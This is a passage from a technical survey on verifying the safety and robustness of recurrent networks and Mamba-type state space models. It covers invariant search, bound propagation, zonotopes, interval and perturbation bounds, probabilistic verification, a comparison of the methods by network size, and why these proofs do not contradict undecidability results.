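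Their invariant search uses the two methods described above, growing a set from the starting states and shrinking one from the set of all states. In one benchmark, a cart must balance a pole. For an RNN with two layers of 16 units, the tool proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever. It took under 3 seconds to show that a network with one layer of 16 units fails for all four. For a single layer of 32 units, one proof took 41 seconds, but two of the other three runs reached the 10,000-second time limit.

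In the pendulum benchmark, with networks of 10 or 20 units in total, the completed runs took between 32 seconds and more than two hours. Three of the twelve runs timed out.

Hosseini and colleagues define their systems broadly enough to include SSMs such as Mamba, but all their experiments with memory use RNNs. They also replace the sines and cosines in the physics with piecewise-linear functions, so the proofs apply to this approximation of the cart and the pendulum.

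### Keeping a larger set than necessary

Computing the exact set of reachable states often takes too long, so many tools compute a larger set that contains it and is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no bad state, the network is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never reach the bad state.

Bound propagation is the fastest method of this kind. It keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit, so the set of states is a box. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with inputs x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1 and a unit z that starts at 0:

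z_t = ReLU(z_{t-1} + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2))

The value of z always stays at 0 because x_2 − x_1 is never larger than x_1 + x_2. Bound propagation misses this because it ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same inputs. It uses only their separate bounds, 0 to 1 for the first inner ReLU and 0 to 2 for the second, which would allow z to rise by 1 at every step and reach 3 after three steps.

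Other descriptions preserve such connections. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a list of directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Two units that depend on the same input can share a direction. A hybrid zonotope adds directions whose multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1, so it can describe many separate pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute the exact reachable states of ReLU RNNs. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds one more of these two-valued multipliers.

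To limit the computation, a user can set a maximum number of choices. The method then replaces some ReLUs with triangles that contain their graphs. If the input x is between −1 and 3, the triangle allows any y with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4. At x = 0, the triangle allows y to be as large as 0.75, although the true value is 0. The method ranks the ReLUs by triangle area and treats those with the largest areas exactly.

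Zhang and Xu tested a system of two carts connected by springs. One RNN with four units models the carts, and another with eight units controls them. The proof covers five steps. They can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find every starting state that leads to it. As with unrolling, the guarantee ends at the last step, and it applies to the carts only as far as the first RNN models them accurately.

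### Guarantees for Mamba-type models

Boxes are much more useful for Mamba, because its gates are diagonal and never negative. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that the recurrence adds no error to the box over any number of steps, once the ranges of the gates and increments are known. The box can still be too large if those ranges are too wide.

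They also give a formula for an invariant box. Suppose a coordinate's gate is between a − r and a + r, with a + r below 1, and its increment is between u − s and u + s. Then no step can leave the interval with centre c and half-width w, where

c = u/(1 − a) and w = (r|c| + s)/(1 − a − r)

For h_t = h_{t-1}/2 + x_t, a = 1/2, r = 0 and u = s = 1/2. This gives c = 1 and w = 1, so the interval is [0, 2], which neither step-by-step search reached. If the gate can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives [−0.5, 2.5]. The upper end is as low as possible, but the lower end is lower than necessary, since h can never be negative.

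Boxes can fail badly when the gate mixes coordinates. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the gate has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). It rotates the state and shrinks it by about 15% per step, so early inputs soon have little effect. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, so the bounds grow by 20% per step. If each input can vary by up to ε, the true state never gets further than 4.7ε from zero, while after 50 steps the box allows each coordinate to reach more than 22,000ε. Discs avoid the problem here because a rotated disc is still a disc.

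For networks with several layers, Xie and Alanwar certify a classification when any number of copies of a passage come before the document. An attacker may alter each copy differently, within set limits. The amount of computation the proof needs does not depend on the number of copies. They trained small models with this guarantee as part of the training objective. Models based on minGRU, a simplified gated network whose gates depend only on the input, kept more than 80% accuracy. For these models, the guarantees for any number of copies covered almost as many documents as the guarantees for the document alone. With Mamba, accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, whereas deployed models round their calculations.

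Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, start from a simple invariant for Mamba. With one standard way of computing the gate and the increment, each coordinate follows the rule

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + (1 − A_t) c_t

where A_t is between 0 and 1 and both A_t and c_t depend on the input. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and c_t. If both lie between −M and M, so does the average. The one-coordinate example also has this form, with A_t = 1/2 and c_t = 2x_t. A finite M exists because each block first normalises its input, which keeps the numbers within known limits.

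Humphries and Midgley then bound how far a small change to the input can move the state. Mamba computes a positive step size from each input, and A_t gets closer to 1 as the step size shrinks. Suppose two runs start from the same state, their step sizes never differ by more than a factor of e^ρ, and their values of c_t never differ by more than η. Humphries and Midgley prove that the two states always stay within η + 2M(e^ρ − 1) of each other. For M = 1, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0, the bound is 0.21. They also construct runs whose states get arbitrarily close to 0.10 apart, so this bound is at most about twice as large as necessary.

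The bounds are much looser for whole blocks. On two-block models trained on one day of orders from a financial exchange, they were more than 100,000 times larger than the largest change that any attack found. The attacks may have missed larger changes, but bounds this loose are unlikely to help certify an individual prediction.

### Estimating how often a rule fails

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how often a network breaks a rule instead of proving that it never does. When a robot stands next to an obstacle, its next action depends on its hidden state, and therefore on how it got there. The paper estimates what share of the possible hidden states would make the robot move into the obstacle.

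Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, as is computing the exact risk that a language model breaks a rule. Marzari and Marchesini derive this from an earlier result that measuring the set of inputs that break a rule is #P-hard for feed-forward networks.

The RNN-ProVe method records hidden states during training and uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state is possible in a given situation. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and calculates what share of them lead to a violation. For a robot on an 8 × 8 grid, controlled by a GRU with 8 units, the estimate was 13.4% and took 0.02 seconds. A slower method that uses the same classifier but computes the share without sampling gave 13.0% in about 17 minutes. On a 16 × 16 grid with 12 units, the slower method did not finish in 45 minutes. The largest network tested had 32 units.

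The classifier lowered the estimate on a 4 × 4 grid from 23.9% to 1.4%, because most random hidden states can never occur.

Like the random tests of surrogate automata in the previous section, this is statistical evidence, not a proof. Marzari and Marchesini add the classifier's overall error rate to the margin of error, which assumes that the classifier is wrong no more often among the states it accepts. Its error rate among those states can be much higher. If only 1% of random states are possible and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the impossible ones, about half of the states it accepts are impossible. Even if the assumption holds, the margin can be too wide to be useful. On the 16 × 16 grid, the estimate was 0.8% with a margin of 2.6 percentage points, so the true share could be zero.

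### What size of network can these tools handle?

| Method | Input length | Sound? | Complete? | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | Fixed | Yes | Yes, for that length | 2 layers of 32 units, 5 steps |
| Bounds that grow with time (Jacoby and colleagues) | Up to a time limit | Yes | No | About 220 neurons, 20 steps |
| Polytopes with invariants (Zhang and colleagues) | Any length within one phase of the task | Yes, apart from numerical errors | No | 7 units |
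| Temporal logic with a time limit (Hosseini and colleagues) | Fixed | Yes | Yes | 2 layers of 32 units, 10 steps |
| Temporal logic without a time limit (Hosseini and colleagues) | Any | Yes, if lassos lie on a single run | No | 32 units |
| Hybrid zonotopes (Zhang and Xu) | Fixed | Yes | Only if every ReLU is exact | 4 + 8 units, 5 steps |
| Invariant boxes (Xie and Alanwar) | Any number of copies of a passage | Yes, in exact arithmetic | No | Small two-layer models |
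| Bounds on state changes (Humphries and Midgley) | Any | Yes | No | Two Mamba blocks |
| RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini) | One situation at a time | No, statistical | No | 32 units |

All these networks are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of weights. Running time depends on the network and the property as well as on size. The tool of Hosseini and colleagues handled two layers of 16 units in seconds but timed out on some questions about one layer of 32.

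### Why these proofs do not contradict undecidability

None of the methods in the table decides whether a property holds for every network and every input length. The complete methods work only for a fixed length, and those that cover every length may fail to give an answer.

More computing time would not remove all these failures. For ReLU RNNs that read words over a finite alphabet, an algorithm can list all candidate invariants made of finitely many polytopes with rational coordinates, and check each one by solving linear inequalities. If every network that accepts nothing had such an invariant, searching for an invariant and an accepted word at the same time would decide satisfiability, which is undecidable. So, as with proofs in a fixed proof system, some networks that accept nothing have no such invariant, however many polytopes one allows.

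These tools also work particularly badly on the networks in the hardness proofs. Siegelmann and Sontag's network quadruples any uncertainty whenever it pops a symbol from a stack, so after a few pops a box around the state covers every possible stack. The counters in Alsmann and Lange's proof have a gate of exactly 1, which makes the denominator in Xie and Alanwar's formula zero, so the formula gives no invariant.

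A network that balances a pole does not need an exact record of past inputs. If the effect of early inputs fades and the outputs stay some distance from the threshold, verification is decidable even in exact arithmetic, as an earlier section showed. In fixed-width arithmetic, the set of reachable states is finite, and for any safe network that set is an invariant. But the set may be far too large to compute, and verification is still PSPACE-complete.

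Engineers can also choose which network to verify. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to be easy to verify, which made it much smaller but no worse at the task. Xie and Alanwar made their guarantee part of the training objective. If a tool returns no answer for one network, engineers can train another and try again.
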